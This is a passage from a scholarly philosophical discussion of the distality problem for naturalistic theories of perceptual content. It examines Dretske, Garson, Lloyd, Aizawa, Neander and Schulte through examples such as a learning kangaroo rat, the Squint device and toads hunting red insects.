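This reply relies on evolutionary history, and not constancy alone, to supply the standard. Shivering has an evolutionary history too, so Burge still has to explain why vision has the function of being accurate and shivering does not. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, and de Sá Pereira both try to explain this by combining constancy with biological function, which Burge refuses to do. De Sá Pereira argues that a predator could hardly catch its prey without tracking it accurately as distance and lighting change, and that accuracy is therefore part of the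 biological function in this case. The objection has less force against Dretske than against Burge, because Dretske used learning and function to explain error and needed constancy only to exclude the proximal signal.

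## Could the content be the whole set of signals instead of the object?

Even perfect constancy shows only that a state is not about any one signal. The state could still have a disjunctive content, which is the whole set of signals joined by "or". Dretske recognised this difficulty and tried to answer it in 1986 by appealing to learning.

### How the set of signals passes Dretske's tests

In the example of the disc, the viewer enters state R whenever one of three patterns is on the retina. Let D be the condition that p1 or p2 or p3 is there. No two of the patterns occur together, so their probabilities given R add up:

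P(D | R) = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1

Before R occurs, the probability of D is 1/2. R therefore meets both parts of Dretske's definition and carries the information that D holds. D is a condition of the retina, so it is just as proximal as p1. D also differs from the "snake or rope" of the disjunction problem, because it joins several signals from one object rather than several objects.

In this example the disc and D occur on exactly the same occasions, so comparing their probabilities cannot favour the disc. If the match were slightly imperfect, the comparison would favour D.

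| Situation | P(disc given R) | P(D given R) | P(R given disc) | P(R given D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A lookalike causes 1% of the occurrences of R | .99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The disc is in darkness on 10% of the occasions when it is present | 1 | 1 | .9 | 1 |

Dretske's notion of primary representation also favours D, as it favoured the eardrum over the bell. If someone projected the three patterns into the viewer's eye with no disc present, R would still carry the information that D holds, but not that there is a disc. Applied strictly, the 1981 argument therefore still places R's content at the retina.

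Using probabilities in more elaborate ways may not help. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) examines 8 basic theories that explain content using only probabilities and causes, and 240 hybrids of them. Some of these theories solve the disjunction problem and others solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

One could simply prohibit disjunctive contents. Schulte has a condition that selects the least disjunctive cause, but Garson considers this condition ad hoc. Dretske himself answered that some animals have no fixed list of signals that could make up a disjunctive content.

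### From one detector to two

Dretske gave this answer in "Misrepresentation" (1986). By then he was working with natural meaning, a notion he took from the philosopher Paul Grice. A ringing doorbell, for example, naturally means that someone is at the door. Slater points out in *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) that natural meaning is a weaker relation than carrying information, because it can rest on a local regularity. No law of nature prevents squirrels from ringing doorbells, but the bell keeps its natural meaning as long as they do not.

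Dretske then defined functional meaning as, roughly, the natural meaning a state is supposed to have. If a fuel gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, its position no longer naturally means that the tank is full, but that is still its functional meaning. Dretske used this difference to explain misrepresentation. People give the gauge its function, so to explain misrepresentation in animals, he needed functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions.

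He began with a creature that has only one detector, a bacterium whose internal magnets guide it away from oxygen. Its magnetic state normally indicates the direction of the field immediately around it, of the Earth's field and of safe water. If a bar magnet draws the bacterium up to the surface, where it dies, the state is wrong about the Earth's field and the water but right about the local field.

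Dretske found no principled way to choose between these contents. He concluded, in a passage Garson quotes, that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

Slater thinks Dretske gave up too soon, since bacteria would probably not have evolved these magnets unless the local field had been some guide to safe water. Dretske had considered a similar point about fruit flies. A light-sensitive cell helps the fly reach humid places by indicating light, because dark places tend to be humid. He held that the magnets likewise help the bacterium avoid oxygen by indicating the direction of a magnetic field. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his task harder with more complex animals, because an opponent can say that an animal avoids snakes by indicating certain sights and sounds.

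Dretske next supposed that an object or condition, F, produces two proximal signals, S1 and S2, and that either is enough to cause R. The signals may reach the animal through two senses, or one sense may use two signs of F. He argued that if the system's function is to enable the animal to detect F, then R can indicate F without indicating anything about the conditions in between.

The last step is too strong. R indicates that S1 or S2 has occurred, but not which one, because either may have caused it. Dretske raised this objection himself and accepted that a second route does not answer it.

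### The appeal to learning

Some animals can learn new signs of F. In associative learning, a new signal that regularly occurs with one that already causes a state comes to cause that state too. For example, an animal that reacts to a light may begin to react to a tone that accompanies it. Only a limited number of signals cause R at any time, but the list can change as the animal learns.

Dretske drew the following argument from this:

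1. R has the function of indicating only a condition that it indicates throughout, which he called a time-invariant meaning.
2. In an animal that learns new signs, R does not indicate any one list of signals throughout.
3. Each new signal is itself a sign of F, so R continues to indicate F.
4. So R has the function of indicating F and not a list of signals.

The conclusion also requires that no other proximal condition stays constant while the list changes.

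### A kangaroo rat learns a smell

Garson illustrates the argument with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Suppose it later learns to detect them by smell too. R is the state that all three signals eventually cause.

At first only the sight and the sound cause R. The rat could learn the smell too, but it may never get the chance. Slater argues that "time-invariant" is ambiguous. It may mean that the list of signals could not change, in which case the rat's ability to learn makes the second premise true but the first hard to believe. If a rat's list in fact stays the same for its whole life, it is unclear why R could not have the function of indicating what is on it. Dretske himself let the doorbell's meaning depend on what squirrels actually do, not on what they might do.

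"Time-invariant" may instead mean that the list does not in fact change. The first premise is then more plausible, but the second is false of a rat that never learns another sign. Two young rats with identical brains and experiences so far would differ in whether they represent snakes, merely because one will later learn the smell.

The same choice arises in interpreting Dretske's probabilities, a problem for which Cohen refers to Loewer's *From Information to Intentionality* (1987). If the probabilities are frequencies within one rat's life, the list of signals is fixed for a sheltered rat. If they cover everything that could happen, the list is open-ended, but the possibilities also include rubber snakes.

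Next, the rat smells snakes several times while seeing or hearing them, and the smell begins to cause R on its own. Dretske's third premise requires the new signal to be a genuine sign of snakes. Slater objects that Dretske guarantees this only by defining learning so that nothing false can be learned, and that real animals do not learn so perfectly. They develop aversions to harmless foods that taste unfamiliar, and they keep avoiding things that no longer signal danger.

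The kangaroo rat might make a similar mistake. Suppose it often meets snakes under a certain shrub, and the scent of the shrub begins to cause R. If a quarter of the occurrences of R now come from the shrub with no snake nearby, the probability of a snake given R falls to .75. The probability that one of the signals on the enlarged list is present remains 1, so by the measure Dretske used in 1981, the list is a better candidate for R's content than the snake.

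The natural reply is that the rat has learned badly. Learning evolved because it usually linked animals' reactions to genuine signs, so linking R to the shrub is a failure of function. That seems right, but it relies on the function of learning to determine which new signals count, whereas Dretske intended to derive the function of R from what stays constant as the rat learns.

Animals are also more selective than the example of the shrub may suggest. Slater describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which two groups of rats received an electric shock whenever they heard a tone. One group also received shocks without the tone. Although these rats received more shocks overall, the tone did not come to suppress their behaviour. So animals associate two things only when the first helps to predict the second, not whenever the two sometimes occur together.

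This supports Dretske's view that learning tends to pick out useful signs. But in the kangaroo rat's case, the smell has to predict the sight or sound of a snake, because those are the only ways the rat has detected snakes so far. An opponent can therefore describe the whole process as linking one signal to others.

### Does any proximal content stay constant?

Once the rat has learned the smell, "sight or sound" no longer covers every occurrence of R, but several other descriptions of the signals still do.

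| Possible content | Does it cover every occurrence of R, before and after the rat learns the smell? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The sight or sound of a snake | Only before | It is not constant |
| The sight, sound or smell of a snake | Yes | It depends on what the rat will learn later |
| Any signal that the rat could learn to link to R | Yes | It is true almost all the time |
| The sight or sound of a snake, or a signal that experience has linked to them | Yes | The link lies in the rat's past |

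The second row shows that the list can grow without the content having to change. Whenever "sight or sound" is true, so is "sight, sound or smell", so R indicated the longer list even before the rat learned the smell. Likewise, throughout the rat's life, R indicates the list of all the signals the rat ever comes to use. Dretske's second premise is therefore false as it stands.

He could object that the smell alone did not cause R in the young rat, but the same is true of a silent, hidden snake that the rat could only smell. A better objection is that the content of the young rat's state would depend on the rat's future. This makes the lifetime list unattractive, although reading Dretske's probabilities as frequencies over a whole life has the same fault.

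The third description avoids that fault by including every signal that the rat could learn, but this makes it almost uninformative. A rat might learn to link R to almost any sound or smell, and at least one of these is nearly always present. If at least one is present on 99% of occasions, R raises the probability that one is present only from .99 to 1, a gain of about 0.01 bits. If snakes are present on 1% of occasions and R occurs only when one is present, R provides about 6.6 bits about the snake. A preference for informative contents would rule out the third description, though Dretske's definition of carrying information allows it.

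The fourth description is a more serious rival. It does not change as the list grows, and it is no vaguer than R itself. One could shorten it to "a signal that the rat has learned to link to R", but that comes close to saying that R means that something has caused R, and a state with that meaning could hardly be wrong. The longer version allows for error, since an electrode in the rat's brain could produce R with no such signal present. But it still classifies too few cases as errors, because R would be correct when caused by a rubber snake that looked real.

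So learning does not remove every constant proximal content. Dretske's best defence is that the smell's learned link to other signals is not a property it has in the rat's nose. The receptors respond to certain chemicals, and the earlier pairings explain only why those chemicals now lead to R. A snake, by contrast, helps to cause R whenever the rat sees, hears or smells one. A theory that required the content to be a present cause of the state could exclude the fourth description on these grounds. But such a theory might exclude that description anyway, and doing so would not exclude the finite list of signals that cause R at a given time.

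### Garson's repair

Garson agrees that Dretske should not have relied on the difference between constant and changing contents. Relying on it suggests that R has two contents, a snake and a temporary list of signals, and that Dretske simply decided to count the constant one. Garson argues that the list is never the content, even for one rat at one moment.

Garson's reason is that content should follow function. Kangaroo rats as a species have a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever signals learning recruits, but none whose function is to produce R in response to a particular list of signals. He does not think this is an arbitrary addition to the theory, because it describes how some animals work.

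This version deals with the sheltered rat. The rat has the same mechanism as other kangaroo rats, and the mechanism has the same function even if the rat never meets another snake. The lifetime list also no longer matters, because the function does not depend on what one rat will learn.

However, Garson states the function in terms of signals, not snakes. If content follows function, R should mean that one of the recruited signals is present, which is very close to the fourth description in the table. Garson can add that the mechanism also has the function of producing R in response to snakes, which it does by responding to signals. But then the mechanism has both functions, which is how the distality problem arose for theories of this kind. His repair is a good argument against any particular list of signals, but it does not rule out a general description of them.

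Schulte (2022) replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that Garson's alternative has two fundamental problems, which he called the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

The repair works only if learning can enable new signals to trigger the state whose content is in dispute, and whether it can is an empirical question. This is plausible for a state of alarm that a rat can enter through its eyes, ears or nose, but less obvious for a state such as the toad's T5(2) activity, or the part of human vision that registers size. A toad may learn to ignore a harmless dummy without gaining any new route to the state that normally represents prey. An animal can also learn to flee from a smell without the smell ever producing the visual state that a snake produces. If many perceptual states cannot come to be triggered by new signals, Garson's solution leaves them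 without a determinate distal content.

Response functions raise another problem if learning can change them. Before the rat learns the smell, its system has the function of responding to sights and sounds. Afterwards, it may also have the function of responding to the smell. If R's content depends on the functions the system has at a given time, learning the smell changes R from one disjunctive content to another, which is the result Garson wanted to avoid.

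He would answer that only the general function matters, because all kangaroo rats share it. But a general function can give rise to more specific ones. The human immune system has the function of producing cells that attack whatever infections the body encounters. After a person has had measles, some of those cells have the function of attacking the measles virus. Similarly, the pathway from the rat's nose to R could acquire the function of responding to the smell of snakes. Garson needs a reason to tie content to the general function alone. Dretske cannot easily supply one, because he held that a state gets its function from what the individual animal has learned.

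### Is learning the right place to look?

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, questions whether individual learning could make the difference Dretske needs. Like Cohen, he finds no clear line between learning and later use, a point he takes from Fodor. This objection applies more clearly to the 1981 theory than to the 1986 argument, which requires that learning remain possible. But it is unclear when the scent of the shrub stops causing errors and becomes a sign that the rat has learned.

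Dennett also objects that the argument excludes innate states. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge. It has had no time to learn what eggs look like, yet Dennett thinks the purpose of the behaviour is clear. Dretske accepted the consequence and told Dennett that he did not believe in innate concepts or beliefs. That may be tolerable for beliefs, but it is much harder to accept for perception, since many animals seem able to see what is around them without first learning new signs of it.

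Dennett adds that if learning can fix the content of a state, natural selection should be able to do so too. Selection also works by trial and error, but over many generations. The ancestors of toads could have gained new ways of detecting prey just as the kangaroo rat gains a new way of detecting snakes. This would extend Dretske's argument to innate states, but the same objections would apply. At any stage of evolution the species has a limited list of signals, and the function of an inherited structure can change. Dennett's example is the panda's thumb, which began as a wrist bone.

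Dennett thinks no hidden fact makes one content the real one. He discusses Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion about why so many animals are sensitive to patterns with vertical symmetry. One could say that the relevant cells detect symmetry on the retina. But before people built churches and bridges, almost the only thing that looked symmetrical in this way was another animal facing the viewer, so the cells are useful because they indicate, roughly, that someone is looking.

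Dennett holds that one can always make a state count as correct by adding alternatives to its content, but that the expanded content does not explain what the state is useful for. This is a good reason to prefer the snake to the list of signals as the content, because neither the rattle nor the smell would harm the rat if no snake were there. But Dennett does not think usefulness is precise enough to determine a single content. He denies that there is a fact about the content that does not depend on how anyone interprets the animal, which is what Dretske wanted.

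Neander, whom Garson also names as a critic of Dretske's solution, has a theory that does not require learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she relies on the difference between means and ends. Natural selection favoured the toad's visual system for responding to patterns of light because that was a means of responding to prey, and not the other way round. The same reasoning applies to a list of signals, however long it is and whether or not it can grow, but it also applies to a single signal. If the difference between means and ends is enough to exclude proximal contents, it excludes them for an animal with one route to an object as well as for an animal with several, so the convergence of routes is no longer what solves the problem.

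## Where must the routes meet for the argument to work?

Dretske turned to learning because he accepted that a state with two routes could still have the content "signal 1 or signal 2". Dan Lloyd (1987), in *Mental representation from the bottom up*, tried to do without learning. He proposed that if a device changes state on receiving information from a single source through several channels, the new state represents that source. Lloyd developed the theory in *Simple Minds* (1989). Kenneth Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, raised objections to it, some of which also apply to Dretske's argument.

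### Squint and its two detectors

Lloyd starts from a weaker relation than Dretske's. For an inner event r to represent an event o, r need only change the probability of o, not raise it to 1. He adds three conditions, which Aizawa interprets as sufficient for representation but not necessary:

1. Multiple channels: r depends on at least two events that occur together, such as the firing of two detectors.
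2. Convergence (here on a source, not on an inner state): all of these events depend on some single event. If several single events fit this description, r represents the one that is most probable given r. If two tie, r is ambiguous.
3. Uptake: r can cause another representation or some noticeable behaviour.

Lloyd also requires the events to be natural. Giving birth is part of a larger natural event, reproduction, but giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank do not together form a natural event. This rule seems to exclude contents such as "a sight or a sound", but only by stipulation.

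Lloyd illustrates the theory with an imaginary device called Squint, which lives on a flat plane and has to move towards light to survive. It has two light detectors, whose fields of view cross some way in front of it. Both send signals to a structure that produces r only when the two signals arrive together, and r switches on a motor that moves Squint forward. A lamp where the fields cross sets off both detectors, but a single lamp anywhere else sets off at most one, so Squint stays where it is.

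Squint can also make mistakes. Two lamps, one in each field beyond the crossing, set off both detectors even though there is no lamp at the crossing. On Lloyd's theory, r represents a single light at the crossing, so r is wrong. The theory doesn't depend on learning, so it allows for innate representations, which Dretske's did not.

### Requiring both signals or accepting either

Lloyd wants two channels partly because detectors sometimes fire spontaneously. Suppose each of Squint's detectors independently misfires on 5% of the occasions when there is no light. They then misfire together on .05 × .05 = .0025 of those occasions, or one in 400.

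In Dretske's arrangement either signal is enough, so the same detectors would give a false alarm on 1 − .95² = .0975 of dark occasions, almost twice as many as a single detector. The table adds three assumptions to the example: a lamp is at the crossing on 10% of occasions, each detector responds to it 90% of the time, and there are no other lamps.

| Arrangement | False alarms in the dark | Lamps detected | P(lamp given r) |
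|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 90% | .67 |
| Both of two must fire | 0.25% | 81% | .97 |
| Either of two is enough | 9.75% | 99% | .53 |
| Two of three must fire | 0.7% | 97% | .94 |

Michael Anderson's *Representation, evolution, and embodiment* describes Lloyd's requirement as a way to avoid detecting too much or too little. Requiring both detectors to fire reduces false alarms but makes Squint miss more lamps. A majority rule, which Lloyd also allows, helps with both false alarms and misses.

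The difference between the two arrangements also matters for the distality problem. If either signal is enough to produce r, r does not carry information about one in particular. But if r requires both, it never occurs without them, so it carries information about each. Squint's state therefore lacks the kind of constancy Dretske wanted.

Lloyd excludes the detectors in another way. Squint's left detector does not cause the right one to fire, so the left one's firing cannot be the single event both channels depend on. That event must be a common cause of both firings. This is a good idea, and it explains why r should indicate a lamp at the crossing and not just a lamp somewhere in view.

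But the idea requires causal dependence, and Lloyd defines dependence using only probabilities. On his definition, b depends on a if P(a | b) is greater than P(b | a), which is true whenever a is more common than b. In the example, each detector fires on 13.5% of occasions and the lamp is present on only 10%, so the definition implies that the lamp depends on each detector.

### Dominoes and a damaged eye

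Aizawa describes an arrangement of dominoes that meets all three of Lloyd's conditions. When domino O falls, it knocks over T1 and T2. Domino R falls only if both T1 and T2 fall, and it then knocks over another row, which starts a motor that moves the box the dominoes stand in. R's fall is a sign that O has fallen, just as uneven tyre wear is a sign of poor alignment, but it is not about O in the way a thought is about its object.

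Lloyd could reply that a box of dominoes fails the uptake condition because it does not really behave, but Squint's motor does no more than the motor in the box. Anderson complains that the uptake condition is nearly empty because it requires a representation to do something but does not specify what.

The dominoes show that Lloyd has not explained what makes something a representation. Artiga and Sebastián distinguish this from the question of why a representation has one content and not another, and the distality problem is part of that second question. Lloyd's conditions could therefore fail as a general theory and still correctly determine which link in the chain a state represents, provided something else makes the state a representation.

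Aizawa also argues that having several channels is not the same as being reliable. Suppose Squint loses a detector, and a surgeon can perform only one of two operations. The surgeon could split the remaining channel in two, which would satisfy Lloyd's conditions but make each half noisier. In the example, if each half misfired on more than about 22% of dark occasions, Squint would give more false alarms than before. The surgeon could instead improve the remaining channel, which would make Squint more reliable but would not give it the several channels Lloyd requires.

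The number of channels also matters less if they do not misfire independently. If an electrical surge sets off every detector at once on 2% of dark occasions, adding detectors cannot reduce the false alarm rate below 2%.

Lloyd could drop the requirement of several channels and rely on reliability alone. But reliability comes in degrees, and Aizawa sees no principled way to decide whether 67%, 75% or 90% is enough for representation. Lloyd cannot demand 100% reliability, because he criticised Dretske for doing so.

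### The light on its way to the detectors

Lloyd assumed that the most probable single event given r would be the lamp's shining. Aizawa replies that the light's passing from the lamp to the detectors must be even more probable, since the lamp cannot trigger r unless its light reaches them. Lloyd's rule about natural events does not help, because the light's passage seems to be as much a single event as the lamp's shining.

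Aizawa overstates the point. Apart from the brief delay while the light travels, its passage cannot be more probable than the lamp's shining, because light cannot arrive from a lamp that has not shone. If r occurs only when the lamp's light has reached Squint, the two are equally probable, and r is ambiguous by Lloyd's own rule.

Light reaching both detectors, whatever its source, is a better rival. Suppose that r occurs 1,000 times in a clear region and 1,000 times in a foggy one, with the following causes.

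| Cause of r | Clear region | Foggy region |
|---|---|---|
| Light arrives from a lamp at the crossing | 960 | 960 |
| Light arrives from two lamps elsewhere | 25 | 10 |
| The detectors misfire while fog hides a lamp at the crossing | 10 | 25 |
| The detectors misfire with no lamp at the crossing | 5 | 5 |

In the clear region, light has reached both detectors in 985 cases, and there is a lamp at the crossing in 970. In the foggy region, these figures are reversed. Lloyd's rule would therefore make r about the arriving light in one region and about the lamp in the other. But the content of Squint's state should not depend on how often there is fog.

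Roche and Sober help explain this mixed result. Only one of the basic theories they examine can favour an object over a nearer cause. On this theory, which is close to Lloyd's rule, a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. They consider this only a small success because the probabilities needed to give the right answer may not be realistic.

The same theory cannot exclude disjunctions, because "lamp or firefly" is always at least as probable as "lamp". Lloyd's rule about natural events may exclude them, but it does not exclude contents that are too general. Aizawa points out that when a state responds to birds, it is more probable, given the state, that a physical object is present than that a bird is.

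### A stage that every route shares

A person with hearing in only one ear can follow a conversation or describe a trumpet solo much as other people can. If the ear provides only one channel, the listener represents the trumpet without meeting Lloyd's first condition, and Aizawa sees no reason to think the condition matters. Lloyd could instead count the many nerve fibres from the ear as separate channels, but Aizawa objects that these fibres converge on the vibration of the eardrum, not on the trumpet. On Lloyd's theory, the listener would then represent the eardrum.

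Aizawa makes a similar point about Squint. Lloyd held that a Squint with one detector represents nothing, because r would indicate the detector's firing just as well as it indicated a lamp anywhere in view. Aizawa adds a second detector without shrinking the region where a lamp can trigger r. By Lloyd's reasoning, this Squint should also represent nothing, although it meets all three of his conditions.

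Several routes can exclude a stage in the causal chain only if at least one of them avoids it. If every route to R passes through a stage, then R never occurs without activity there, apart from misfires later in the chain. That activity therefore has a probability of 1 given R, however many separate routes lead to or from the stage.

| How the object reaches R | Shared stages before R |
|---|---|
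| Through many nerve fibres from one ear | The eardrum and the small bones of the ear |
| Through either ear | A stage in the brainstem where signals from the two ears join |
| Through one eye, at different distances | The retina and the optic nerve |
| Through sight or hearing | Any stage in the brain where the two pathways join before reaching R |

The routes often share causes beyond the object as well. Everything Squint detects from a lamp, through any detector, depends on the current in the lamp's circuit. Convergence therefore cannot rule out the current as what Squint represents, which is why Dretske also needed the idea of primary representation.

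Activity at a shared stage can still vary. A nearby trumpet and a distant one make the eardrum vibrate differently, so even a listener with one ear may have a state that carries no information about any single pattern of vibration. But when the routes converge at the eardrum, a broader condition of it remains a possible content of the state, such as vibrating in one of the ways a trumpet makes it vibrate. This is a more natural candidate for content than "a sight or a sound", because it concerns one part of the body.

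### Do two senses avoid the problem?

Sight and hearing together can rule out more proximal conditions as the content of R than several nerve fibres from one ear can. Light from a snake reaches the eye and the sound of its rattle reaches the ear, with no receptor common to both routes. If either can cause R, no condition of the eye alone, or of the ear alone, has a probability of 1 given R. But the two pathways must join somewhere to produce the same state, as they do in the cells of a cat's superior colliculus that respond to both light and sound.

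For the argument to work, the routes must first meet at R, the state whose content is in question. If they do, they share no earlier stage, and the argument excludes each individual stage between the snake and R, though not the disjunction of the sight and the sound. If the routes join earlier, in a state J that then causes R, J occurs whenever R does, and convergence gives no reason to prefer the snake to J as the content of R.

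Strictly, even a cell that both pathways reach directly has a shared stage before it fires, because its membrane voltage must first cross a threshold. One can reasonably treat that stage as part of R. But this doesn't solve the problem for later states, such as the belief that there is a snake ahead or the decision to run away. These all come after the pathways have joined, so the argument cannot rule out the joining state as the content of any of them.

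A defender could say that later states inherit the content of the joining state. That seems right in many cases, but some mental states are about other mental states, such as the belief that one is seeing something red. The theory would need a way to distinguish states that inherit an earlier state's content from states that represent the earlier state.

Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that probabilities alone cannot make this distinction. Suppose red things cause a visual state that normally produces the belief that one is seeing something red, but something else that usually accompanies red things in this environment can produce the belief without the visual state. The belief may then correlate better with red things than with the visual state, in which case a theory based on correlation would make it a belief about red things and not about seeing. The extra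 route would thus exclude the visual state from the belief's content, even though the belief is about that state.

Two senses may not need to join for a state to have distal content. Artiga and Sebastián discuss the hypothesis that infants perceive an object's path behind a screen as continuous more readily when sight and sound give the same information about it. In their example, one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent the path. They do not defend the hypothesis, but they think a theory of content should not rule it out in advance. If it is true, each network represents the path, and the two need not converge on a single state.

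### Why the nearest cause usually correlates best

Chris Eliasmith, Marius Usher and Robert Rupert have each proposed a theory on which, roughly, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on most strongly. In Usher's version, the object must make the state more probable than anything else does, and the state must make the object more probable than any other inner state does.

Artiga and Sebastián object that such theories favour proximal causes. The fusiform face area, a part of the human brain, responds strongly to faces, but a face affects it through earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. A state in the face area that depends strongly on faces will normally depend even more strongly on that earlier activity. The same reasoning applies at each step until only the state's last trigger is left.

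Roche and Sober note that Artiga and Sebastián assert this without proving it, and they give a proof for theories that compare how probable each cause makes the state. The idea is simple. If an object affects R only by way of a signal s, then:

P(R | object) = P(R | s) × P(s | object) + P(R | no s) × P(no s | object)

P(R | object) is a weighted average of the probabilities of R with and without the signal s. Since s makes R more probable, this average is lower than P(R | s) unless the object always produces s. For example, if R occurs 95% of the time when s is present and 1% of the time when it is absent, and the object produces s 90% of the time, then P(R | object) is .95 × .9 + .01 × .1 = .856.

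A second route can change the result, because the object no longer affects R only through s. Suppose the sight and the sound of a snake each lead to R 80% of the time alone and 96% of the time together. Suppose also that a snake always produces both, and that half of all snake-like sights come from silent ropes. The probability of R is .96 given a snake but only (.96 + .80) / 2 = .88 given a snake-like sight, so the snake is a better candidate than the sight. But once the pathways have joined, the snake affects later states only through the state where they join, so the original result holds again.

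Sebastián and Artiga give an example of pathways joining within vision. Different parts of the visual cortex process colour and movement, and a later state combines their results to represent a moving red object. They argue that this state depends at least as strongly on the activity that represents movement as on the object. That is not true in general, since that movement activity also occurs when green objects move. Their argument works better if the object is compared with the combined activity for red and movement, because the later state normally requires both.

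Eliasmith accepts that a brain state probably depends most strongly on another brain state that passes energy to it. He therefore adds the condition that a state cannot represent anything in the computational description of how the brain produces that state. Artiga and Sebastián object that computations operate on representations, so the condition assumes part of what a theory of content is meant to explain. The condition would also prevent brain states from representing other brain states to which they are computationally related, and it would not exclude proximal causes outside the brain, such as light on its way to the eye.

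They think a theory could do better by appealing to function, since a state may correlate best with a nearby cause and still have the function of representing something further away. They add that it is then not obvious that correlation still has an important role.

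## Can constancy settle content through biological function?

Correlation alone tends to give a state content that is too proximal, so a theory of distal content needs something more. Karen Neander and Peter Schulte both look for it in biological function. Neander relies on the direction of causation and does not require several proximal routes. Schulte reintroduces constancy and uses the history of natural selection to decide which occasions count.

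### Neander's rule for distal content

On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what its system has the function of responding to, so it matters which property of a cause is responsible for the response. Balthazar quotes the test she uses. An event causes a response because it is D, and not because it is Q, if and only if:

1. The event causes the response.
2. If the event had been D but not Q, the response would still have occurred.
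3. If the event had been Q but not D, the response would not have occurred.

The cardboard experiments with toads follow this pattern.

A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much it matters whether a state's content must be among its causes. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are no snorf here. On Neander's theory, it means that something is red, because the absence of snorf does not cause the state.

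To choose between the object and the signals, Neander uses the difference between means and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her analysis in two clauses. A perceptual state R has the content that C is present, and not that some more proximal cause is present, if:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to the more proximal cause, it did so because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

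Garson states the same rule in terms of information. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern, so the worm is the content. This asymmetry is just the direction of causation, because Neander defines information causally, so that an effect carries information about its cause. Dretske's definition cannot be the one used here. If worms always produced the pattern and nothing else did, each would have a probability of 1 given the other, so by his definition each would carry information about the other.

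Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether this rule is consistent with the rest of the theory. Their doubt is understandable because the rule excludes some of the causes that the system has the function of responding to. Schulte defends Neander on this point, and he seems right to, since a function can be necessary for content without being sufficient for it. He objects instead to the contents that the rule selects.

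### Insects that turn red

Schulte imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolved to try to catch these insects only when the insects are red. The potassium makes the insect red, the red surface changes the light it reflects, and the light causes a state in the toad's midbrain. Responding to red was a means of responding to potassium. By Neander's rule, the state therefore represents that something rich in potassium is ahead, but she holds that perception represents surface properties, not hidden ones.

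The kimu example does not raise this difficulty, because the absence of snorf has no effect on the colour of the sunrise. For the same reason, Neander can deny that an ordinary toad's T5(2) activity represents food. A worm's food value does not cause the worm's shape, so the toad's visual system is not sensitive to food value, though it would be sensitive to potassium.

Neander might appeal to her test for properties. A potassium-rich insect that wasn't red would not attract the toad, and a red insect without potassium would, so the toad responds to the colour. But the same comparison favours the retinal pattern over the insect, because a red insect that produced no pattern would not attract the toad either, while the pattern alone would. If Neander applies the test to successive links in the causal chain, it makes the retinal pattern the content. If she doesn't, the test can't rule out contents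 that lie beyond the surface.

She could instead accept that perception sometimes represents hidden properties, which Garson mentions as her alternative to changing the rule. That would be a minor concession if the only problem case were one imaginary insect. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte argues that the rule arguably gives the wrong contents in real cases too, such as smell. When molecules from a ripe fruit reach an animal's nose, for example, the rule would seem to imply that the animal's perception represents the fruit, or even the sugar inside it, rather than the odour in the air.

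### Schulte's argument from normal causes

Schulte keeps Neander's response functions but replaces her rule with an argument from constancy. The argument relies on normal causes, which are causes of the kind that operated when the system acquired its response function. Only triggering causes count, such as turning the key to start a car, and not causes that explain why the trigger has its effect, such as how the engineers built the engine. A toad's state could therefore represent the light or the worm, but not the growth of the toad's eye.

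Schulte's example is the T5(2) cells. According to the passage that Balthazar quotes, these cells normally respond to an elongated object 1 centimetre high both when it is far away and its image is 2 degrees high, and when it is close and its image is 32 degrees high. Those angles correspond to distances of about 29 and 1.7 centimetres. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A normal cause of R was present on every occasion of the kind that led selection to favour the system.
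2. On those occasions, prey at different distances produced different retinal patterns.
3. So no single retinal pattern is a normal cause of R.
4. Prey of the right size and shape was present on all of those occasions.
5. So the system has the function of producing R in response to the prey, but not in response to any particular pattern.

Balthazar calls the first premise the Breadth Requirement. It resembles Dretske's demand that the content have a probability of 1 given the state, but it applies to fewer occasions. For Dretske, one lookalike in a hundred was enough to stop R from carrying information about the object. On Schulte's theory, drifting twigs do not affect the content, however often toads snapped at them, because the toads gained nothing by it. History also helps determine which distances and lookalikes count, as channel conditions did for Dretske.

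On every relevant occasion the image was between 2 and 32 degrees high, but an image in that range is not enough to produce R in a toad with size constancy. An object 10 centimetres high at a distance of 29 centimetres has an image about 20 degrees high, and it would not produce R. R accompanies an image size combined with matching signs of distance. One of these combinations was present on every relevant occasion, and the list of them is a disjunctive proximal content.

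Schulte excludes the list with a further condition. The content of a perceptual state is its "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause", in words that Garson quotes. In metaphysics, a natural property is roughly one that marks a real similarity between the things that have it. Prey animals of the same size are alike in that respect, whereas the various combinations of signals seem to have little in common apart from their causes and effects. (Balthazar's main objection to Schulte is that they do have something in common.)

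Another condition deals with the potassium. If several normal causes are equally natural, the content is the one nearest to the perceptual state. Suppose toads saw the red insects in varying light and their colour vision compensated for the changes.

| Possible content | Present on every relevant occasion? | Natural? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular retinal pattern | No | Yes | It is not a normal cause |
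| Any one of the retinal patterns | Yes | No | The naturalness condition excludes it |
| A red insect | Yes | Yes | It is the content |
| An insect rich in potassium | Yes | Yes | The immediacy condition excludes it |

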